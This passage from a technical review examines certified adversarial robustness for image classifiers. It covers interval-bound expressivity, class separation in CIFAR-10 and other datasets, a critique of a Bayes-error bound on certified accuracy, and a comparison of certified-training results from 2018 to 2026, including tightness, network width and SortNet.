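In the 9-bit format, the construction uses about 3.5 million box tests even for the constant function 1 of a single input, which a single bias could represent. The count is this high because all 29,161 boxes appear at each of 120 levels.

A counting argument like the one for real numbers shows that some targets need large networks, with or without interval bounds. Specifying a function that assigns 0 or 1 independently to each float32 value between −1 and 1 takes about 2.1 billion bits, so most such functions need at least about 67 million 32-bit weights. With m inputs, the number of bits is 2.1 billion to the power m.

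In *On Minimum Depth and Width of Floating-Point Neural Networks*, Park, Park and Hwang study how deep and wide ReLU networks must be to represent all functions on floats. They report that rounding can require larger or more complicated networks, and that the difficulty depends on the kinds of numbers the network receives.

### Other arithmetic and trained networks

The exact bounds in the 2025 theorem depend on a fixed order of addition, and its list of common activations assumes that the software rounds them correctly. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) allows any order of addition and small errors in the activation. It shows that whether networks can represent every function on floats depends on a form of distinguishability. Networks cannot do so with broad classes of activation implementations, which extends earlier isolated examples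 such as the correctly rounded cosine. These results concern the network's values at single inputs, so they do not establish that exact interval bounds are still possible with other orders of addition or activation errors.

Two related papers are also about values at single inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) covers more activations and a larger range of inputs than the interval theorem. *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Hwang, Park and Park, 2024) gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for universal approximation when numbers have a fixed number of digits after the point. Many popular activations, including the sigmoid, meet the sufficient condition.

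These results do not tighten the bounds of an existing network. The badly weighted ramp network n₁ from the first example still has the bounds [0, 3/2] on [0, 1] in float32, because every number in that calculation is a float and nothing is rounded. The 2025 construction, like the 2020 one, requires complete knowledge of the target, so it is not a training method.

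## What the data allow: class separation and irreducible error

Most of the existence theorems so far assume a robust classifier and show that a certifiable network can match it, but the data may not permit a robust classifier. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, their boxes overlap, and no classifier can be correct throughout both. Many such pairs in a dataset would limit certified accuracy for every network and proof method, but the standard image datasets contain almost none.

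### Distances between differently labelled images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for the closest images with different labels. They compared every training image with the rest of the training set, and every test image with the training set. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs from some ImageNet classes. The table gives the smallest l∞ distances, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The last column gives α for the closest pair of training images with different labels.

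| Dataset | Usual ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.30 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.67 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.06 |

The SVHN row leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, because one image appears twice with different labels and another is mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

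For CIFAR-10, the class separation of 0.212 is 54 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Two boxes of radius 8/255 take up 16 of those steps, leaving a gap of 38. The boxes would touch at a radius of 27/255, so α, the ratio of the two radii, is 8/27, or about 0.30. The impossibility result of Mirman and colleagues requires certificates at every α below 1, which here means every radius below 27/255.

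Yang and colleagues do not list distances between pairs of test images. The closest pair of training images is 54 steps apart, and there are 25 times as many training pairs as test pairs, so it would be surprising if any test pair were closer than 16 steps.

Distances this large also guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues prove that if points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that predicts the class nearest to the input is right at every point and robust at every radius below r. For example, if every pixel of a CIFAR-10 training image changes by up to 8 steps, the resulting image is still at least 46 steps from every training image of another class, so the prediction stays the same.

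### A certified network that memorises CIFAR-10

Because of this separation, the network with one bump per training image, described earlier, gets interval certificates for all 50,000 images.

With m = 3,072 inputs, this construction needs about 1.5 billion ReLUs using the 2020 bumps and about 0.6 billion using those of Wang and colleagues. The number of ReLUs grows in proportion to the number of images, whereas the number of possible bumps in the general construction is exponential in m.

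Much smaller networks are possible, because the gap of 38 steps leaves room for a gentle slope. Let the box around an image run from aⱼ to bⱼ in coordinate j, and define

bump(x) = ReLU(1 − k · Σⱼ [ReLU(xⱼ − bⱼ) + ReLU(aⱼ − xⱼ)]).

Inside the box, every inner ReLU is 0, so interval analysis gives exactly 1. A box around an image of another class lies at least 38/255 away in some coordinate. One inner ReLU is therefore at least 38/255 on that whole box, and the others are nonnegative. With k = 255/38 ≈ 6.7, the input to the outer ReLU is at most 0, so interval analysis gives exactly 0.

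This bump takes 2m + 1 = 6,145 ReLUs, which halves the total again, to about 307 million. The bumps can also share inner ReLUs. A stored pixel has only 256 possible values, so each coordinate needs at most 512 different inner ReLUs, or 1.57 million for all coordinates. Adding one outer ReLU per image brings the total to about 1.62 million. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained had 1.8 million. Sharing does not reduce the number of non-zero weights between the two layers, which is still about 307 million, twice the number of pixel values in the training set.

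Adding the 10,000 test images takes 10,000 more ReLUs. If the test images are as well separated from one another as they seem to be, interval analysis alone certifies 100% accuracy for the resulting network on the CIFAR-10 test set at ε = 8/255. Building the network requires the test labels, so nobody would accept it as a classifier, but it proves that neither the benchmark's images nor the looseness of interval bounds forces certified accuracy below 100%.

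Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how large a network must be, in terms of the same ratio α, to memorise data robustly when no certificate is required. For Euclidean balls around N images with α below 1/(5N√m), about √N parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, just as they are for plain memorisation. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that threshold is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The number of parameters needed in the worst case rises with α. For l∞ boxes with α above 1/2, some datasets force the first hidden layer to have at least as many neurons as the smaller of N − 1 and m. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has α below 1/2, and even if this bound applied, the 3,072 neurons it requires would be a modest number.

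### Separated data can still be hard to learn

The memorising network still cannot classify new images. Separation alone cannot help, because it is a weak property in high dimensions. Two images are far apart in l∞ distance if just one of their 3,072 values differs a lot. In a set of 50,000 images of uniform random noise with random labels, the closest pair with different labels would be about 0.92 apart, over four times the distance in CIFAR-10. A memorising network could certify all of these images at a large radius, but no classifier could do better than guessing on new ones.

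Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns the full distribution of images, but they measured only samples, so they do not claim perfect robustness on all future images. They argue that images from different classes must rarely be close together, since no image in the test sets is close to a training image of another class. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier suggested that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, but their argument used an artificial distribution whose features come from overlapping Gaussians. Yang and colleagues see no sign of such overlap in the image datasets.

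They blame training instead. The most robust methods they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed this difference for two of the methods and raised their test accuracy.

Fitting the training images is a problem too. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) compute the lowest error that any classifier could have on a given set of images under attack (*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*). They link images of different classes whose perturbation balls overlap. A classifier can be robustly right on at most one of two linked images, so the links determine the lowest possible error. For CIFAR-10 with Euclidean balls of radius 2, this error is 0, while the best certified model they found on a leaderboard had an error of 80%. An l∞ box of radius 8/255 fits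 inside a Euclidean ball of radius 1.74, so their result independently confirms that the boxes around images of different classes do not overlap.

Dai and colleagues also trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes with 1,000 images each, using TRADES, which trains on attacked images. The network's error under attack stayed near 60% at a radius where the best possible error is close to 0. They attribute the gap to the optimiser or to the functions the network can represent.

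### An upper bound from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, calculate a much more pessimistic upper limit of 67.49% on the certified accuracy of any classifier for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a quarter of the radius used above. Their method gives lower limits at larger radii.

Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can have on a given distribution. It is above zero when the same input can carry different labels. If a blurred photograph shows a cat in 90% of cases and a dog in 10%, the best guess is still wrong 10% of the time. Zhang and Sun extend the idea to perturbations:

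1. They estimate how probable each image is within each class by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill of probability on every training image and adds the hills up.
2. They spread this probability evenly over the perturbation box around each point, because a robust classifier has to give the whole box one label. The classes now overlap more.
3. They assign each point to its most likely class, spread the result over the box a second time, and mark every point where two classes now meet.
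4. All the probability from step 2 that lies in the marked region counts as error. Elsewhere, only the less likely classes do.

On Moons, an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped classes and a known distribution, step 2 raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% at ε = 0.15. The final limit is 85.72%, and the paper's own network, trained for certification, reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10, its certified network reached 60.12%, and the paper cites 62.84% as the best result by 2023. The paper takes the small gaps between these figures and their limits as support for the theory.

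However, the formula is flawed because it applies the perturbation twice. Let the only inputs be 0, labelled A, and 1, labelled B, both equally likely, and let ε = 0.4. The boxes [−0.4, 0.4] and [0.6, 1.4] do not overlap, and a threshold at 0.5 classifies every point in them correctly, so the true limit is 100%. Applying the perturbation again widens the boxes to [−0.8, 0.8] and [0.2, 1.8], which overlap between 0.2 and 0.8. A quarter of each original box lies in that region, so the formula gives an irreducible error of 25% and a limit of 75%. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) restates the formula as the exact minimum error of any classifier, which this example contradicts. The paper also argues that the limit rises if a classifier may be wrong on a small share of each box, but a certificate allows no errors anywhere in the box.

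For CIFAR-10, the estimated distribution matters even more than the flaw. If the distribution consisted of the training images alone, the same formula would give an error of 0 and a limit of 100%. At ε = 2/255, spreading twice gives boxes of radius 4/255, and the closest images with different labels are 54/255 apart, so their boxes don't overlap. The entire 32.51% error therefore comes from the kernels that kernel density estimation places around the images. Narrow kernels would bring the limit close to 100%, while wide ones would make the classes overlap and lower it. With 5,000 images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the data provide very little information about how wide the kernels should be.

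A measured result also exceeds the limit. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reported a certified accuracy of 68.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with a standard accuracy of 86.2%. The classifier uses randomised smoothing, which means it predicts the class that a network returns most often when random noise is added to the input. The certificates come from sampling, and each has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which could explain about 0.1 of the 0.71 points above the limit.

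This is weaker evidence than the two-point example. With 10,000 test images, the excess is only about 1.5 standard errors. Salman and colleagues also chose the best of many models by this measure, and some of those models had extra training data. However, they certified Euclidean balls of radius 0.435, which contain the l∞ boxes and many other points, so the classifier may well be robust on the boxes for more than 68.2% of the images.

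Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that real datasets are well separated. They reply that photography and compression lose information, which inevitably makes some labels uncertain, and they cite CIFAR-10H, a relabelling in which human annotators gave more than a third of the images no single fixed label. This is a fair point about new photographs, but the uncertainty does not limit the score on the benchmark, where every test image has one label that decides whether a prediction is correct.

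Even for new photographs, ambiguous labels seem to cause little error. An image on which a few annotators disagree still has a most likely label, and a classifier that predicts that label is usually right. Zhang and Sun themselves estimate the Bayes error before any perturbation at between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Perturbations of 8/255 would add to this only where photographs of different classes come within 16 brightness steps in every pixel, or where an ambiguous image lies that close to a clear one. It is unknown how often that happens among all possible photographs, but Yang and colleagues compared more than a billion differently labelled pairs in CIFAR-10 and found none that close.

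## 2018–2026: the accuracy that interval-trained networks reach

At ε = 8/255, the CIFAR-10 images allow a certified accuracy of 100%, but the best ReLU network on record reaches 35.84%. At 2/255, the best figure is 65.08%. The shortfall has four obvious explanations: the bounds are too loose, the networks have too few neurons, the optimiser fails to find good weights, or the networks fit their training images but do poorly on new ones. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others and differs between the two radii.

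### The record on CIFAR-10

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained on a mix of the ordinary loss and a loss computed from the interval bounds. Later methods changed the mix:

- CROWN-IBP (2020) uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds, similar to DeepPoly's, for the output.
- SABR (2023) searches for an adversarial perturbation and computes interval bounds only on a small box around it.
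- MTL-IBP (2024) adds the interval loss, with a weight w, to the loss on an attacked image, with weight 1 − w.

The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP can be lower than the network's true worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove that the network is robust. A separate verifier has to prove robustness after training.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture trained only against attacks. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), trains the certified network to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), uses only the teacher's outputs. It trains the network so that its class probabilities on an attacked image match the teacher's on the original image.

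Other researchers retuned the existing methods. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared them under uniform conditions and found that the newer methods' claimed advantage shrank considerably once the older methods were well tuned. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, automatically searched 300 settings on each benchmark for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy.

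The table gives accuracies in per cent. It includes SortNet, a network without ReLUs from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022).

| Year | Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Source of the certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | – | – | 49.49 | 32.04 | Mixed-integer solver |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 | 53.97 | 46.29 | 33.38 | Fast bounds |
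| 2021 | IBP, new initialisation | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 | Fast bounds |
| 2022 | SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 | Lipschitz-based |
| 2023 | SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 52.38 | 35.13 | Complete verifier |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 | Complete verifier |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP, *CTBENCH* | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 | Complete verifier |
| 2026 | CC-Dist, De Palma | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 | Complete verifier |
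| 2026 | IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 | Complete verifier |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 | Complete verifier |
| 2026 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 | Complete verifier |

"Fast bounds" means an incomplete verifier that runs once per image. The complete verifiers had a time limit of ten to thirty minutes per image, and an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time.

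The choice of verifier matters much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 2/255, a complete verifier certifies 63.24% of the test images for the original MTL-IBP network. Fast bounds certify only 51.35%, slightly less than they do for the plain IBP network of 2021. At 8/255, the complete verifier certifies 35.44% and fast bounds certify 34.64%. Most of the progress at the smaller radius therefore comes from networks that were trained with intervals but need a stronger method to certify them.

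The interval weight w fits this pattern, since MTL-IBP uses w = 0.004 at radius 2/255 and w = 0.5 at 8/255 in De Palma's experiments. At the smaller radius, training is almost entirely adversarial, with a small amount of interval loss to help the verifier.

At 8/255, certified accuracy has risen by 3.8 points since 2018 and by less than one point since 2021. The differences between the latest methods are too small to rank them. CC-Dist had a mean certified accuracy of 35.05% over six training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points. The 35.52% in the table comes from its first run.

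The published figures are probably also too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a held-out fifth of the training images instead, they got worse trade-offs at both radii. If this left the networks with fewer images to learn from, that may explain some of the drop.

### How far behind attacked networks they are

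Networks trained only against attacks do much better when they are also tested with attacks. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.69% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but nobody has proved that the network is this robust.

This accuracy is about twice the certified record, but the two networks differ in other ways besides their training goal. Melis and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because their teacher and student networks share an architecture. They test both networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

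| ε | Network | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The zeros come from only ten images per teacher, and the verifier could not certify any of these images within 1,000 seconds. De Palma tested 500 images with similar teachers and certified 1.2% of them at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

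At 8/255, the network of Wang, Pang and colleagues is 34.85 points ahead of the certified record. It leads the teacher by 28.70 points. The teacher was also trained only against attacks, but with a different architecture and without generated images. The teacher leads the student by another 5.30 points. The remaining 0.85 points come from images on which the attack on the student failed but the verifier found no proof.

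A perfect verifier could therefore add at most 0.85 points for this student, or 3.31 points at 2/255. More computing time would not help much either. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, and the best trade-offs stayed the same.

Loose bounds thus do little to explain the low certified accuracy of finished interval-trained networks, although they explain the teacher's well. Training against the bounds makes a network easy to verify, but it lowers the student's standard accuracy by 20 points at 8/255.

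### What tight bounds cost

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They define a network's tightness as the width of the best possible output interval divided by the width of the interval that the analysis returns. A tightness of 1 means the bounds are exact, and 0.01 means they are 100 times too wide.

Computing the best interval for a whole network is hard in general. But on a very small box of radius ε around an image, each ReLU usually stays either on or off, so the network is linear there. If its active weights form the matrices W₁, …, W_L, the best interval has radius |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε. Interval analysis gives |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε, which can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents weights of opposite sign from canceling.

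The two ramp networks from the first section are a simple case. On the slope, both have a true output radius of ε. Interval analysis gives a radius of 2ε for n₁ and ε for n₂, so their tightness is 1/2 and 1, respectively.

This measure describes tiny boxes, but it is also close to the exact ratio for larger ones. On a small MNIST network, the two differed by less than 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1.

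Mao, Müller and colleagues show that a two-layer linear network has a tightness of 1 exactly when, for each input and output, the nonzero products of the two weights along each path between them all have the same sign. If no weight is zero, a network with d inputs and d outputs can have freely chosen signs for only 2d − 1 of its d² input–output effects, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10. Such a network cannot compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ together with exact bounds, because three of the four effects are positive, which would force the fourth to be positive too, but it is negative.

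Zero weights remove this restriction. If one hidden neuron passes on x₁ and another passes on x₂, the second layer can form both the sum and the difference, and each input reaches each output by a single path. A linear network with enough hidden neurons can therefore compute any linear function with exact bounds. The restriction still applies when each hidden neuron has nonzero weights to many inputs and outputs, as is usual after training.

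Interval analysis gives very loose bounds for networks with random initial weights. In a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden neurons, the expected radius of the tightest possible bounds is 0.056 times the radius that interval analysis computes. This ratio falls inversely with the square root of the width and exponentially with depth. For seven linear layers at least 500 neurons wide, it is below 0.0002.

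Training then changes the tightness, and how much depends heavily on the method. The next table shows results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. PGD is ordinary adversarial training. COLT runs attacks inside over-approximations of the hidden layers and uses no intervals. IBP-R adds a weak interval penalty to adversarial training. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard | Certified |
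|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

Standard accuracy falls at both radii as tightness rises. It is 18.2 points lower with IBP than with PGD at 2/255, and 27.1 points lower at 8/255. The IBP network at 8/255 has nearly exact bounds, so its low certified accuracy is due to the network's own inaccuracy.

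Certification does not always require tight bounds. At 2/255, the IBP-R network's bounds are about 30 times too wide, yet a complete verifier certifies 62.0% of the images, 10.7 points more than for the IBP network. At 8/255, the percentage is 3.1 points higher for the IBP network. More ReLUs can switch within larger boxes, which makes verification harder when the bounds are loose.

The five methods differ in other ways, so the table alone does not prove that tightness causes the loss. A more controlled experiment varied only the size of SABR's small box at 2/255. When this box is the full perturbation box, SABR is the same as plain IBP. As the box shrank from there, tightness fell, and both standard and certified accuracy rose until the box had 0.4 times the full radius and tightness was below 0.5. When Melis and colleagues lowered the interval weight in AD-CERT on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset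 with 200 classes, certified accuracy similarly rose at first and then collapsed.

Intervals therefore contribute to the gap through training, which sacrifices accuracy to produce usable bounds. But this describes only the networks that training finds. By the 2020 theorem, a ReLU network with almost exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous classifier, so tight bounds do not require lower accuracy when network size is unlimited.

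### Are the boxes too close together?

Mirman and colleagues offered their three-point limit as an explanation in 2021, but the limit requires boxes that come arbitrarily close to touching. α reaches 1 when the boxes touch, so if the limit were the main problem on images, certified accuracy should be lowest where α is highest.

| Dataset and radius | α | Best certified accuracy of a ReLU network |
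|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.07 | 65.08% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.27 | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.30 | 35.84% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.81 | 94.00% |

MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have almost the same α, but their certified accuracies differ by more than 60 points. MNIST at 0.3 has by far the most crowded boxes, yet Kaulen and colleagues reached 94.00% certified accuracy on it with plain IBP training. α describes the closest pair of training images, so all other pairs are even further from touching.

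MNIST is an easier classification task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of α. It does show that nearly touching boxes are not enough to cause low certified accuracy. Since CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also has no nearly touching boxes, the theorem, though correct, explains this gap poorly.

### More neurons

If the networks were too small, larger ones should do better. Most of the experiments use CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. It has about the same layout as the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, which had 230,000 hidden neurons and 17 million parameters.

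Mao, Müller and colleagues doubled the width of CNN7 and obtained small changes:

| ε | Method | Standard, normal width | Standard, double width | Certified, normal width | Certified, double width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.93 | 68.06 | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43 | 80.46 | 60.87 | 62.03 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 | 79.89 | 62.84 | 63.28 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 47.35 | 47.83 | 34.17 | 33.98 |
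| 8/255 | SABR | 50.78 | 51.56 | 34.12 | 34.95 |

The paper states that the extra width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but for IBP at 8/255 certified accuracy falls slightly. In the other settings it rises by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which the paper notes is similar to the gains from several years of new training methods.

There is also a theoretical reason for width to help. If the images vary in only k directions, a linear layer with k neurons can store each image without loss, and a second layer can restore it. But these two layers enlarge a box around the image. For k = 100 random directions in a space of very many dimensions, interval analysis multiplies the box's radius by about 64, and even the smallest possible box around the layers' actual outputs has about eight times the original radius. With one neuron per pixel, the layers could copy the image and leave the box unchanged.

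Another experiment, at 2/255, varied the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times its normal value and measured interval-certified accuracy on the training images. Accuracy kept rising with width, but by less and less. At 16 times the normal width, the network has over three million neurons by the count above. The memorising network from the previous section certifies every training image at 8/255 with about 1.6 million. Its neurons are connected differently, so the comparison is rough, but a shortage of neurons is unlikely to be the reason the wide networks fail to certify their whole training set.

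Kaulen and colleagues also compared several architectures at 2/255. A wider CNN7 gave very good trade-offs overall, but the standard CNN7 gave more than half of the best trade-offs for SABR. They shortened the verifier's time limit for this experiment, which may have favoured smaller networks.

Widening networks has brought only small gains, so adding neurons to current architectures and training them with current methods seems unlikely to close a gap of 30 points. Much larger networks, or networks with different connections, might still do better if training could make use of them.

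### Better weights for the same network

Training has certainly failed to find the best weights in some cases, because later researchers found better ones for networks of the same kind. The original SABR network for Tiny ImageNet had a standard accuracy of 28.85% and a certified accuracy of 20.46% at ε = 1/255. Kaulen and colleagues used the same method with better settings and reached 40.61% and 28.86%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, their search raised SABR's standard accuracy from 79.24% to 81.96% and its certified accuracy from 62.84% to 64.11%.

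The automatic search also improved older methods. Gowal and colleagues had moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the interval loss during training, but later researchers dropped this transition as unnecessary. The settings that the search found include it, along with a longer initial phase without interval bounds, so that the network learned to classify before it learned to be verifiable.

Training with a teacher network can improve the weights further. De Palma trained the same network with and without a teacher, six times each. At 2/255, the teacher raised the mean standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and the mean certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. The student has no additional neurons, so training without a teacher had failed to find weights that were better on both measures.

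At 8/255, the same improvements had little effect on certified accuracy. With a teacher, the mean rose from 34.89% to 35.05%, a difference well within the variation between runs. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, the best certified accuracies they list for IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all lie between 34.4% and 35.4%. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

Such close agreement suggests a common cause. *CTBENCH* reports that certified networks also share many of their mistakes, which would be surprising if each training run got stuck at a different bad solution. But the methods all use interval bounds and nearly the same architecture, so the common cause could equally be a weakness of interval training or a real limit of the network.

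### Training images and new images

A network that can be certified on its training images but not on test images generalises poorly, while one that can't be certified on either is underfitting. Researchers usually report certified accuracy only for test images, but the width experiment above measured it on training images, as did a similar experiment on depth.

Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks with three to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Interval-certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then declined. In principle, a deeper network can do at least as well as a shallower one on the same data, because the extra layers could pass their inputs on unchanged and interval analysis loses no precision on such layers. The decline therefore comes from training. Generalisation cannot explain it, because accuracy was measured on the training images.

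The results for wide networks also suggest that the interval loss restricts a network so much that it cannot fit even its training images. If generalisation were the only problem, a network of normal width would already certify almost all of those images, and adding neurons would not help there.

For adversarial training, the findings of Yang and colleagues point to poor generalisation and those of Dai and colleagues to underfitting.

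Extra images should help mainly with generalisation. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on images generated by a diffusion model, without using outside photographs, and raised the record accuracy under attack at 8/255 by 4.58 points. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) applied the idea to certified networks and found significant gains for four models, across l∞ and Euclidean perturbations. De Palma notes that SortNet can also benefit from generated images.

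So generalisation also limits some certified networks, but underfitting is probably the larger problem for ReLU networks with heavy interval training. More training images are unlikely to help much if the network cannot be certified on the existing ones.

### Networks without ReLUs

At 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the table, 40.39%, which is 4.55 points above the best ReLU network. Its standard accuracy is also higher than AD-CERT's.

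SortNet extends the l∞-distance networks described earlier. A SortNet neuron takes the differences between its inputs and a stored point, sorts them by size, and computes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If all the weight is on the largest difference, the result is the l∞ distance. As in l∞-distance networks, a perturbation of at most ε changes each output by at most ε, so a prediction is certified if the correct class leads by more than 2ε. This bound on the change in outputs holds for any allowed weights, so it requires no special training.

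*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that standard Lipschitz networks, which have a limited Lipschitz constant, cannot represent robust classifiers for some datasets. It uses Boolean functions, whose inputs are strings of zeros and ones. An l∞-distance network with two layers can represent every Boolean function, but shallow GroupSort networks cannot.

The construction for l∞-distance networks is short. Let S be the set of strings on which the function equals 1.

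1. For each string v in S, one neuron computes the l∞ distance from the input to v. This is 0 if the input is v and 1 if it is any other string.
2. The output neuron computes the l∞ distance between these values and the point (1, 1, …, 1). This is 1 if the input is in S, because one of the values is then 0. Otherwise it is 0.

With a threshold at 1/2, this network is provably robust at every radius below 1/2, the largest possible range because different strings are a distance of 1 apart. Such networks therefore avoid the kind of limit that Mirman and colleagues proved for ReLU networks under interval analysis.

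SortNet loses its advantage at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.94%, 8.14 points below AD-CERT's. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, it is 18.18%, compared with 30.67% for the best MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues. A low Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness everywhere, and at small radii this may restrict the network more than the task requires.

De Palma takes the result at 8/255 as a sign that ReLU networks "may have fundamental limitations in this regime", but these cannot be limits on what the networks can represent. SortNet's scores are continuous functions of the image, so by the 2020 theorem some ReLU network makes the same predictions on the test images, and interval analysis alone certifies at least 40.39% of them. This network reproduces the predictions of a classifier that learned from training images and works on new ones, unlike the network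 that memorised CIFAR-10. The same reasoning applies at 2/255 to the smoothed classifier of 2019, which reached 68.2%, apart from the small chance of error in its certificates.

These ReLU networks may need far more neurons than CNN7, or weights that gradient descent does not find. SortNet shows that the images themselves do not limit certified accuracy to 36%, and that the choice of neuron can affect it more at this radius than eight years of improvements to interval training.
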